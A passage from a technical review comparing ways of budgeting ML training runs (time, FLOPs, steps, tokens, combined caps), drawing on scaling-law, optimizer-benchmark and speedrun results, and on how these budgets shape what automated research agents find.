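where N is the number of non-embedding parameters and ω is about 47,500 for the Chinchilla models. In a small model the embeddings are a large share of the total, and the share shrinks as the model grows. N therefore grows faster than the total, and a fit that uses N gives a steeper exponent.

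With one published set of constants, their equations give an exponent of about 0.76 for the smallest models and 0.51 for very large ones. In between, the exponent rises to about 0.85 at N of about 10 million, where embeddings make up half of the parameters. In the reference program of Auto-Research Arena, the embedding tables and output layer similarly hold half of the 50.33 million parameters. The choice of counting rule can therefore matter a great deal in an automated search, even though it hardly matters for a frontier model.

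Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that counting explained only part of the discrepancy. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up with 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, and corrected one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent for each of their two datasets.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
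| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the output layer's FLOPs | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the learning-rate warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Leaving out the output layer understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. Correcting this accounts for 48% of the total change on one dataset and 38% on the other, although these shares might differ if the corrections were made in another order. The other large effects came from training choices. Kaplan's warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire best run for some small models. The batch size of 524,288 tokens was also too large for these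 models. Autoresearch uses the same batch size by default, and halving it produced one of the biggest gains that Karpathy's agent found.

The two explanations are compatible. Pearce and Song set out to explain the exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan's team had already adjusted for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88. Both reject Hoffmann's suggestion that learning-rate decay was a main cause.

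Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, partly because embeddings store useful information about language. Porian and colleagues include the output layer but not the input embedding table. This count is closer to the arithmetic a program performs, so it suits a FLOP budget better.

In 2026, Saunders and colleagues reproduced almost the whole gap by counting one set of runs in three ways. The exponent was 0.75 when they left out the embeddings and the output layer, 0.62 when they included only the output layer, and 0.56 when they included both. The last figure is uncertain, because fitting only the two smallest budgets would have given 0.45.

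Such differences still make studies hard to compare. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) had to convert older scaling laws for images and video to total compute before using them alongside Chinchilla's law for text. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) add in *(Mis)Fitting*, their survey of scaling-law research, that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can change a study's conclusions.

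A counting error doesn't distort a comparison if it is the same percentage for every candidate. Kaplan's error was far larger for small models than for large ones, so it distorted the choice between them. An agent that changes the vocabulary, depth or attention windows can cause the same problem, because the percentage error can then vary between candidates. A FLOP budget should therefore be reported with its counting rule, just as a time budget should be reported with its hardware and timer.

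### The time that FLOPs miss

The main objection to counting FLOPs is that the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time. Bartoldson and colleagues timed a forward pass of ResNet-50 on an A100. Splitting its large matrices into pairs of smaller ones made the network slower, despite greatly reducing the FLOPs. The network became much faster when they removed its normalisation operations, even though this hardly changed the FLOPs.

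Memory traffic explains most of this. Normalisation does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so the chip spends most of its time moving data. At the same FLOP count, some operations took ten times as long as others. Time rose in proportion to FLOPs for square matrices of about 4,096 or more on each side, so the correlation that Schwartz and colleagues relied on holds for large matrix multiplications. The trace in Auto-Research Arena leaves out normalisation, even though it is one of the slowest operations per FLOP.

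A FLOP count also leaves out the time it takes to start each operation. The CPU has to send every operation to the GPU, and if the GPU finishes before the next one arrives, it waits. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured this delay during inference. With small batches, the language model BERT took the same time regardless of how much arithmetic the batch required. Adding layers made it slower, but widening them did not. Another model, Funnel Transformer, needed less arithmetic than BERT but ran more slowly.

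These results apply less directly to training, where large batches usually keep the GPU busy. The reference program's utilisation is about 50%, so waiting for the CPU is probably not its main problem. But an agent that keeps shrinking the model or the batch could make it the main problem, and Fernandez and colleagues expect the overhead to matter more as GPUs get faster.

Operations also differ in how easily a GPU can divide them among its cores. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment on convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over an image. It kept the FLOPs constant while changing the sizes of the image and the filter. On an RTX 4090, as on the laptop GPU in the original study, arithmetic from a larger image ran in parallel more easily than arithmetic from a larger filter.

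The original study proposed a formula for converting FLOPs into time, with constants fitted to each GPU. Barba Roque and Cruz found that it generally underestimated the time on the newer chip, where small changes in layer size caused sudden jumps. They had to guess at some undocumented details of the fitting, so their results do not rule out a better correction, but they suggest that anyone who needs to know the time should measure it.

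Supporters of FLOP budgets can reply that better software removes some of this slowness. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, two systems that compile the model before running it were on average 34% and 71% faster than ordinary PyTorch when processing one input at a time. Software can also reduce memory traffic by combining operations, but the chip still has to read the weights and data, so a method that needs a lot of data for little arithmetic may stay slow even with good code. Researchers can't use a FLOP budget to distinguish such a method from one that is slow only because its code is poor.

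## The case for counting steps or tokens

Time and FLOPs measure the resources a training run uses, but some researchers care more about how much a model learns from each update or piece of text. Some count steps because they want to compare learning algorithms without also comparing the code that runs them. Others count tokens because they expect good text to run out before computing power does. Steps and tokens give the same ranking only if every candidate uses the same batch size.

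### The optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has two timed tracks, a short one with a target loss of 3.28 and a medium one with a target of 2.92, according to *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*. Jordan later created track 3, where the winner is the entry that reaches 3.28 in the fewest steps, however long they take. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay and the initial weights.

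Everyone must train the same 12-layer model on FineWeb. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) describes each step as processing 524,288 tokens in one forward and backward pass. Each rule blocks one way to reduce the step count without improving the optimizer.

| Rule | What an entrant could do without it |
|---|---|
| Same model | Reach the target sooner with a larger or better-designed model |
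| Same dataset | Train on text that is closer to the validation text |
| 524,288 tokens per step | Use a larger batch, so that each step learns from more text |
| One forward and backward pass per step | Calculate several gradients and count them as one step |
| Average loss below 3.28 by a set margin | Submit one lucky run |

The margin depends on the number of runs. If L is the average loss of n runs with different random seeds, an entry qualifies when (3.28 − L) × √n is at least 0.004. A single run must therefore reach 3.276, but four runs need to average only 3.278.

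When the batch size is constant, saving steps also saves tokens. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that a new optimizer, HyMUON, reached about the same loss in 3,200 steps as Muon did in 3,250. The 50 steps saved amount to 26.2 million tokens, or 1.54% of the training text.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* describes methods that are slow but need fewer steps as "valid and desirable" in this track, the reverse of how they are judged in the time contest.

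Jordan distrusts published optimizer results and so tests optimizers in contests. In a remark quoted in varunneal's post about Muon, Jordan sees no relationship between publishing good-looking results for an optimizer and whether it works, and adds, "I only trust speedruns." The remark is about speedruns in general, but it also applies to track 3. Anyone can tune the baseline in an open contest, so a weak one is unlikely to last.

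*Leaderboard* (2026), a shared log for agents working on the track, lists Muon at 3,600 steps with one pair of settings and 3,500 with another. Later tuned versions needed 3,325 and 3,250. Better settings alone cut Muon's step count by about 10%, which is several times HyMUON's gain over the tuned version.

A new optimizer is harder to test on a time record. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) adapts programs from past speedrun records to a variant of Muon, and notes that their settings had been heavily tuned for the original Muon. A new optimizer can lose because the rest of the program suits the old one. Track 3 reduces this problem by letting entrants retune the schedule and initial weights, although they still can't change the model.

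### How batch size separates steps from tokens

The optimizer estimates from each batch how the weights should change. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and a larger one averages out some of the noise, so the optimizer can safely make a bigger change. While the estimate is still noisy, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed, and total tokens hardly rise. Once the noise is low, doubling the batch again saves few steps and nearly doubles the tokens. The critical batch size is the size around which this shift happens.

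A common approximation for the cost of reaching a given loss, with the learning rate tuned for each batch size, is

steps = S × (1 + C/B)

tokens = S × (B + C)

where B is the batch size in tokens, C is the critical batch size and S is the fewest steps that any batch size could achieve. The fewest possible tokens are S × C, which very small batches approach.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
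|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Four times critical | 1.25 | 5 |

If an agent can choose the batch size, a step budget favours huge batches and a token budget favours small ones. Neither extreme is usually the fastest on one GPU. Very small batches leave the chip idle, and very large ones make it process text that improves the model little. Larger batches are more attractive with many GPUs, because the GPUs can split a batch but must still make the updates one after another.

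Step and token counts can diverge widely. In a test described in the documentation of Forgather, a machine learning software project, raising the batch size from about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens cut training from about 36,000 steps to 4,500. Measured in steps, this is an eightfold saving, although the model was trained on the same amount of text.

The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer. In Forgather's large-batch runs, Muon reached a loss of 2.693 and AdamW 2.755. A study titled *Muon* likewise finds that Muon stays data-efficient at large batch sizes, and reports that it reached the target loss with about half as much training as AdamW. Track 3's constant batch size therefore favours optimizers that work well at 524,288 tokens per step.

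### Speedups measured in tokens

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

They measure speedup in tokens. For each model size, they fit a curve to AdamW's results:

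loss = αD^(−b) + β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and α, b and β are fitted constants. They then take the final loss of another optimizer and solve the equation for the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach it. If Muon reaches a given loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3. The method turns a fixed-budget result into a fixed-target result without training AdamW to the same loss.

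Papers on new optimizers had often reported speedups of about twofold over AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute many of these speedups to poor settings for AdamW. Several earlier papers used a recipe from GPT-3 with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the peak learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as AdamW with the old recipe but no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

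Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They ran the full procedure only for the smaller runs, and at larger sizes they retuned just the settings that mattered. For most of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs, they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs.

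After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, Soap and Kron, multiply the gradient by a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell as models grew, from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, with eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, Muon no longer beat AdamW on standard tests, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15.

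The ranking also changed with the amount of training text. Muon was the best of the matrix methods at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. A contest with one small model and one target can't show either trend.

*Benchmarking Optimizers* (2025), a study by Semenov and colleagues from the same month, also varied batch size, model size and run length, but found that AdEMAMix and Mars, two methods that average gradients to reduce noise, outperform Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Semenov's team used batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens in its most heavily tuned experiments, whereas Wen's team used at least 400,000. Noise matters more in small batches, so methods that reduce it gain more there.

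The hardware probably determined the batch sizes. Wen and colleagues had 128 Google TPU chips, roughly equivalent to 12 H100s, and needed large batches to keep them busy. The other team appears to have used one to eight H100s. Step and token counts don't depend on chip speed, but the hardware can still influence the result through the choice of batch size.

This explanation comes from one side of the dispute, and it doesn't cover the other team's runs with 720 million parameters and batches of a million tokens, where Muon should have done well. Wen and colleagues again attribute those results to tuning. They had found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best on a model of similar size, while the other team had used 0.001 to 0.002.

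*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a possible remedy for the shrinking advantage. Its method, Hyperball, replaces weight decay in Muon or Adam. It keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant and makes each update a set fraction of that size. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW in tokens, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster.

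Track 3 shows almost none of this improvement. Muon needed 3,325 steps both with and without Hyperball, and the final losses were 3.2782 and 3.2790. An agent searching for fewer steps on the small model would have had little reason to keep a change that helps a larger one.

### The price of a step

The main objection to counting steps or tokens is that the time and compute each one takes can vary. An optimizer can do much more work per update without using more of either budget. In *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle makes this criticism of his own earlier comparison, which gave AdamW and Muon the same number of steps although Muon's took longer. He calls the flaw "wall-clock blindness".

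The step counts on track 3 show how much longer a method's steps can take before it loses its lead in wall-clock time. The AdamW baseline needed 5,625 steps and tuned Muon needed 3,325, so Muon finishes first unless its steps take more than 1.69 times as long. KL-SOAP with Hyperball, the best entry in Wen, Dang and colleagues' comparison, needed 3,125 steps, so its steps can take only 6% longer than Muon's before it loses its advantage. In AlgoPerf, Muon's steps took up to 1.96 times as long as the baseline's, so both margins could matter in practice.

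Supporters of step counts can reply that a method's steps often become faster after someone shows that the method is worth using. Muon became practical when Jordan replaced an exact calculation with a fast approximation. Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by tokens partly because earlier work had reduced the extra computation of matrix methods to under 10% per step. Large batches also reduce the optimizer's share of the computation, since it updates the weights once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains. In Forgather's large-batch test, Muon took 37.9 minutes and AdamW took 38.2.

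This reply holds for large savings but not for small ones. If a method needs 1.4 times fewer tokens, a 10% overhead still leaves it about 1.27 times as fast. If it needs 1.1 times fewer, as Muon did at 1.2 billion parameters, the same overhead cancels the gain. A search that counts steps can therefore find methods worth writing faster code for, but someone has to time them before using them to save money.

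### When text is the scarce resource

Some researchers count tokens because they expect a shortage of text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, so developers will have to train on the same text many times. If so, the useful question is how much a model can learn from a limited dataset given plenty of training time.

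Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turns that question into a contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest validation loss wins. The limit applies to distinct tokens, not tokens consumed, so entrants may repeat the dataset as often as they like. A run of 960 passes, or epochs, consumes 96 billion tokens and still meets the limit.

Q Labs argues that a speed contest "filters out an entire class of algorithms", such as evolutionary search, compute-intensive optimizers and large models with heavy regularisation. Regularisation restrains a model from simply memorising its training text. In a short run on fresh text there is little to memorise, so regularisation mostly slows learning. After many passes over the same text, it can determine whether a larger model helps at all.

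The contest's baseline illustrates this. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 1.4 billion without enough regularisation, but better with heavy weight decay. Q Labs therefore chose the larger model, with a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. It trains in about 47 minutes on eight H100s, costs about $12 and reaches a loss of 3.402.

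All four tracks still have a time limit, though the unlimited track's is very generous. The table gives the results as of early May 2026.

| Track | Compute limit | First entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Eight H100s for 15 minutes | 3.428 | 3.332 |
| Limited | Eight H100s for 1 hour | 3.402 | 3.195 |
| Two-hour | Eight H100s for 2 hours | 3.203 | 3.144 |
| Unlimited | 64 H100s for 7 days | 3.402 | 3.001 |

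The tracks give some support to Q Labs' argument. By April, the one-hour record used a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, while entrants in the unlimited track had made their models larger. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, also did well in the unlimited track. Training eight copies of the baseline instead of one lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.264, but took nearly seven hours.

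But many of the gains in the one-hour track came from ordinary changes to the architecture and learning rate, which a time-limited search could also have tried. Q Labs acknowledges that speedruns have improved data efficiency, because using less text is one way to train faster. In the early speedrun records, for example, the number of tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

In June 2026, Mandal and colleagues reported a loss of 2.987 in the Slowrun setting. Every two epochs, their method lowers the learning rate, saves a copy of the model, and raises the rate again so that the next copy differs somewhat. Later copies learn from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. The final prediction is a weighted average over the copies.

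With 256 epochs in total, this method reached a loss of 3.003, and eight independently trained models reached 3.048. The method matched the eight models after about 56 epochs. Extending it to 960 epochs lowered the loss to 2.987, a small gain for nearly four times the training. Mandal and colleagues calculate that the final result is about 12.9 times as data-efficient as the nanochat baseline.

A data budget ignores the compute used for prediction. The best version at 256 epochs combines 128 copies of the model, so every prediction requires 128 forward passes, although 16 copies do almost as well. The method also uses a small extra set of text to choose the weights for the average. The models never train on that text, but a strict data budget would have to include it.

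A limit on data is harder to use in an automated loop. At 47 minutes a run, an agent could try the Slowrun baseline about 12 times in ten hours, compared with about 100 five-minute experiments in autoresearch. Shorter runs would allow more trials, but text might not be scarce in them. The reference program of Auto-Research Arena processes about 665,000 tokens per second, so in five minutes it could go through Slowrun's dataset only twice. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text. An agent doing five-minute runs would therefore see little benefit from methods for learning more from repeated text, unless its dataset were much smaller.

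## The case for using several measures at once

Some researchers argue against relying on time, FLOPs, steps or tokens alone, because each measure leaves out some resource use that matters to somebody, and because measures that usually agree can diverge for an unusual program. The second reason applies directly to automated searches, which look for unusual programs.

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed case for using several measures at once in *The Efficiency Misnomer*. They call the measures "cost indicators" and warn against calling a model efficient because it does well on one of them. The table groups the indicators they discuss.

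| Indicator | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Storage for the model's weights | How often the model uses each weight |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic | Memory access, and operations that must wait for one another |
| Speed | Performance on one machine | Performance with other chips, frameworks or programmers |
| Memory | Whether the program fits on a chip | How long it runs |
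| Data | Examples needed to reach a given quality | Computation per example |
| Money, energy, carbon | The bill or the environmental cost | How much of it comes from local prices and power supply |

Even speed can mean either throughput or latency. A machine that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second has a throughput of 100 examples per second, but its latency, the wait for any one result, is one second.

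### Rankings that reverse

Dehghani and colleagues compare three versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models:

- The standard Transformer stores separate weights for each layer and uses all of them for every token.
- The Universal Transformer stores one layer and applies it repeatedly. With eight applications, it has about an eighth of the layer weights of a standard eight-layer model of the same width, but does the same arithmetic.
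- The Switch Transformer has layers that store many alternative blocks, called experts, and it sends each token through only one expert in each of those layers. It has a great many weights but does little arithmetic per token.

When quality is plotted against parameters, the Universal Transformer does well and the Switch Transformer falls behind the standard Transformer. The ranking reverses when quality is plotted against FLOPs or throughput. A researcher who looked only at parameters could therefore choose the wrong design to scale up.

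A second experiment shows the same problem within one family of models. Dehghani and colleagues made a small vision transformer larger by adding layers or by widening them. The table shows four of the resulting models, with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Billion FLOPs per image | Milliseconds per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
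| 24 narrow layers | 50.8 | 2.25 | 0.32 | 55.7 |
| 32 narrow layers | 65.0 | 2.98 | 0.43 | 58.8 |
| 48 narrow layers | 93.4 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8 |
| 12 wide layers | 101.5 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3 |

The 48-layer model beats the wide model by 3.5 points when both use about 4.4 billion FLOPs per image, but the wide model beats the 24-layer model by 2.6 points when both take about a third of a millisecond per image. Deeper models take longer for the same number of FLOPs because layers have to run one after another, whereas a chip can do much of the arithmetic within a wide layer in parallel.

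These timings come from Google's TPU v3 chips and are now mainly of historical interest. The argument still applies because both unusual designs have current counterparts. Marin's 129-billion-parameter model, like a Switch Transformer, uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token. The agents in Auto-Research Arena arrived at a model that applies one stored layer eight times, as a Universal Transformer does.

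### Why matching one measure is not enough

Researchers often try to make a comparison fair by giving both models the same number of parameters or the same FLOPs. Dehghani and colleagues show how either method can still produce an unfair comparison. ByT5, a model that reads bytes instead of word pieces, needs almost no embedding table. Its developers enlarged the layers to make up for the missing parameters, which made the model much slower than others with the same parameter count.

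Matching FLOPs caused a different problem for Perceiver IO, a model that saves arithmetic by shortening its input. To match its FLOPs, the developers shrank the baseline, BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Such a small baseline was likely to lose.

Dehghani and colleagues advise researchers to plot quality against every available indicator, without highlighting any one of them, and to limit claims to the set-up they tested. When no single way of matching models is clearly fair, they recommend showing several. They also warn that if the designer of an automated architecture search assumes the indicators are interchangeable, the search may use a great deal of compute and find only impractical models.

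They also concede that most indicators agree when the candidates are variants of one model family, so using several measures matters most when an agent can rewrite the model.

### Time on a reference machine

Combining measures is easier if each one is comparable between machines, which elapsed time is not. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, propose a partial solution called reference system time (RST). They choose one machine and software version as the reference and measure how long a program takes per step there. They can then train the program on any machine and convert its step count into time:

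RST = steps completed × time per step on the reference machine

Auto-Research Arena's reference program takes about 0.8 seconds per step on an A100, so a budget of 600 seconds allows about 750 steps. On a GPU half as fast, those steps would take 1,200 seconds, but the run would still count as 600 seconds of RST. A candidate that takes 0.6 seconds per step on the A100 would get 1,000 steps on either machine.

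RST keeps the main advantage of a time budget, since slow steps still use up more of the budget. It also removes fluctuations caused by background jobs or a changing clock rate. But the result still depends on the reference machine, because an operation that is slow there counts as slow on every machine.

The method suits a study of a few programs better than an automated loop. Kaddour and colleagues average the time per step over 1,000 steps. At 0.8 seconds per step, that would take more than 13 minutes, longer than the training run. A loop could time perhaps 50 steps instead, but it would have to repeat the timing for every edit that affects speed, and it would need access to the reference machine. A program whose steps slow down during training would also need a separate timing for each phase.

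### Six efficient-training methods on equal time

Kaddour and colleagues used RST to test six methods proposed to speed up training. They gave each method budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single GPU. The models were a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, timed on an RTX 3090, and T5-Base, timed on an A100.

Comparing two methods at the same wall-clock time can mislead if only one has finished its learning rate schedule, because models usually reach their best score only after the learning rate has fallen to its final value. Suppose a baseline and a new method both train for 100,000 steps, with a learning rate that falls over those steps, and the new method finishes in 8 hours instead of 10. At 8 hours, the new method looks better because it has completed its schedule and the baseline has not, but a baseline with an 8-hour schedule might have matched it.

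Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several of the original papers. They require the schedule to use the same unit as the budget. Autoresearch already does this, because its learning rate depends on the fraction of the 300 seconds that has elapsed.

The table shows each method's average score minus the baseline's, with both trained for the same time. The BERT scores are from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the T5 scores are from a test of how well a model follows written instructions. Kaddour and colleagues did not train T5 with the two methods that select data.

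| Method | How it tries to save time | BERT at 6, 12 and 24 hours | T5 at 6, 12 and 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer stacking | Starts with a shallow model and copies its layers to deepen it | −0.3, +0.6, +1.1 | +4.7, +0.9, −0.6 |
| Layer dropping | Skips random layers during training | −0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | −2.7, −3.9, −1.5 |
| Selective backprop | Learns mainly from examples with a high loss | −1.8, −1.2, −0.4 | – |
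| RHO loss | Prefers examples that a second model finds easier | −1.4, −1.3, −0.5 | – |
| Lion | Replaces AdamW with a simpler update | −15.0, −5.8, −6.5 | −13.4, −7.6, −5.8 |
| Sophia | Adds information about the curvature of the loss | −3.1, −6.7, −5.6 | −7.5, −6.8, −5.4 |

Layer stacking produced the clearest gain, 4.7 points on T5 after six hours, but that gain had disappeared by 24 hours. Two small gains remained on BERT at 24 hours, though the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that none of the six methods improved results on these tests with a 24-hour budget. They tested only single-GPU runs of up to a day, so the methods might do better in much longer runs.

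Kaddour and colleagues then checked whether the time budget explained the methods' poor results. Choosing the examples made training take about 1.7 times as long with selective backprop and 5.3 times as long with RHO loss. When they ignored this extra time and gave each method as many steps as the baseline, RHO loss reached a slightly lower validation loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score, and selective backprop showed no clear gain. Sophia also gave no speedup when they ignored the time spent on its curvature estimates. A step budget would therefore not have given these methods a clear advantage either.

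Using several measures doesn't correct for a poorly tuned baseline or for an advantage that holds only on certain models. Sophia's developers reported a twofold speedup over AdamW in steps, total compute and elapsed time, but Kaddour and colleagues did not find this advantage in their tests on other models.

Layer dropping better supports the case for using several measures. Its developers had made 186 passes over their dataset. Kaddour and colleagues used fresh text throughout training, but when they cut the dataset so that training made about 180 passes, the baseline began to overfit and layer dropping helped prevent it. The method is useful when text is scarce, which training time alone would not show.

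### Three ways to combine measures

The simplest approach is to report every measure, as Dehghani and colleagues recommend. This discards no information and takes little extra work, since a training script can log time, tokens, steps and memory in the same run. But readers can use the report to rank two programs only if one is at least as good on every measure. Otherwise, they have to decide which measure matters most.

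A trade-off curve plots quality against resource use and includes each program that no other program beats on both. In the vision transformer experiment, the wide model is not on the curve for FLOPs, because the 32-layer model is more accurate with a third fewer FLOPs. The wide model is on the curve for time, however, because the 32-layer model takes 23% longer.

A curve can also show how a ranking changes with budget size, as Kaddour and colleagues' three budgets do for layer stacking. It can do the same for search budgets. Bespoke Labs, which runs a 24-hour benchmark of research agents, finds that the agents' rankings change with the length of the evaluation window.

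Using several measures requires more training. Separate runs of 6, 12 and 24 hours take 42 hours in total, compared with 24 for the longest alone. Curves also become less selective as measures are added, because a program needs to do well on only one of them to pass. A loop that kept every passing program would have to divide its experiments among them.

The third approach is to minimise one quantity and put limits, or caps, on the others:

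minimise the target cost, subject to loss < threshold and every other cost ≤ its cap

Chen and colleagues cap several measures at once in Auto-Research Arena, where one task is to find the smallest model with a BPB below 1.05, no more than 239.1 million FLOPs per token and no more than 44.0 GiB of training memory. The last two caps match the reference program's compute and memory use. Caps prevent an agent from reducing its use of one resource by greatly increasing its use of another. But a program gets no credit for staying far below a cap, and one that exceeds a cap by 1% fails however good it is otherwise.

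### Money or energy as a common price

Another option is to convert all resource use into a single unit, such as money. Dehghani and colleagues calculate the price of training as time × number of chips × the cloud provider's rate. On a single rented machine, price ranks runs in the same order as elapsed time, but it becomes useful when a search can choose between machines. Five minutes on a GPU at $3 an hour costs 25 cents, and ten minutes on one at $1 an hour costs 17 cents, so the slower run is cheaper. If the second hourly rate doubled, the ranking would reverse without any change to either program.

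Energy use does not depend on rental prices, and chips can report their own power use. But Bartoldson and colleagues point out that it still depends on the hardware, and that even on one machine, running more slowly can save power. Carbon emissions are even harder to compare, because two identical runs can have different emissions if their electricity comes from different sources.

A common unit does make it possible to add the cost of training to the cost of using the model. Dehghani and colleagues cite a formula for the carbon footprint:

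footprint = (training energy + queries × energy per query) × CO₂ per unit of energy

Suppose model A takes 10 kilowatt-hours to train and 1 watt-hour per query, while model B takes 14 kilowatt-hours and 0.6 watt-hours. B uses less energy in total after 10,000 queries. Choosing the model that uses less energy therefore requires a forecast of the number of queries, which a five-minute experiment cannot supply. A price also doesn't determine how much a lower loss is worth, so a search still needs a fixed budget, a fixed target loss or an exchange rate between price and loss.

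### One number for an automated search

The main objection to using several measures is that an automated search needs one number to accept or reject a change. If an edit cuts training time by 5% but raises memory use by 10%, neither a table of results nor a trade-off curve determines whether to keep it.

Using the other measures only as caps addresses this objection. The loop first checks that the candidate is within every limit, then compares a single number with the best so far.

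The designer must still choose which quantity to minimise, and that choice can determine whether an edit counts as an improvement. Suppose a loop minimises BPB and caps both time and total FLOPs at the Auto-Research Arena reference program's values. If an edit raises utilisation from 51% to 60%, the run would reach the FLOP cap after 510 seconds, with the same number of steps and about the same BPB as before, so the edit would not count as an improvement. If the loop instead minimised time, with caps on BPB and FLOPs, the same edit would count as a 15% reduction in time.

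The level of each cap matters too. Adding a ninth layer gave one of the largest gains in Karpathy's 126-experiment session. In the Auto-Research Arena reference program, a ninth layer of the same width would add about 10% to the FLOPs per token, so a cap at the current level would rule it out however much it improved BPB. To allow such changes, the designer has to decide in advance how much extra arithmetic to permit and raise the cap by that amount.

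## Whether the budget changes what a search finds

Two automated experiment loops with different budgets may keep different changes and end with different programs, even if their agents try the same ideas. Experiments with research agents show signs of this, but part of the difference came from the agents' different rules about what they could edit.

### Which changes the budgets disagree about

Suppose a change lets a program reach the same loss in r times as many steps, and each step uses k times as much of a resource as before. The program then uses r × k times as much of that resource in total. The change saves steps if r is below 1. It saves time, FLOPs or tokens if r × k is below 1, where k is measured for that resource.

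The table shows three invented examples. The last four columns give the new total divided by the old one, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Change | r | k in time | k in FLOPs | Steps | Tokens | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that learns more per step but has slower steps | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| A faster kernel (a low-level GPU routine) with the same output | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
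| Half the batch size, starting from the critical size | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The optimizer does better under step, token and FLOP budgets but worse under a time budget, because training takes 6% longer. Faster code could reverse the time result if it brought the optimizer's steps below about 1.18 (1 ÷ 0.85) times the length of the old ones. The kernel helps only under a time budget, while a step budget is the only one under which the smaller batch does worse. The smaller batch's r of 1.5 comes from the approximation for the critical batch size given earlier, and its k of 0.5 assumes that throughput does not fall.

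If a change, such as a better learning rate, does not affect the time, FLOPs or tokens used per step, k is 1 in every unit and all four budgets give the same result.

One disagreement can lead to others, because an agent builds each experiment on the last change it kept. A loop that kept the new optimizer would then tune its settings, while a loop that rejected it would tune the old optimizer's. Chance can also make two searches with the same budget diverge, so a difference between single searches is only weak evidence that the budget caused it.

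### One starting program and nine targets

Auto-Research Arena comes closest to a controlled test, because it varies the quantity that agents minimise but keeps the starting program and permitted edits the same. Chen and colleagues set up nine tracks. Five cover training (time, tokens, steps, FLOPs per token and peak memory), one covers the number of parameters, and three cover the memory and time needed to run the finished model.

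On every track, agents may change the architecture, optimizer, training schedule and inference code. The winner is the candidate with the lowest value of the target among those that have a BPB below 1.05 and stay within the track's caps on other resources. The threshold is slightly higher than the reference program's score, which leaves room for structural changes. Each search has 100 experiments of up to 600 seconds on one A100, and all searches use the same 631 million tokens of text.

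Chen and colleagues compared seven search methods, which they call harnesses:

- Sequential Search keeps one program and tries one change at a time, much like autoresearch.
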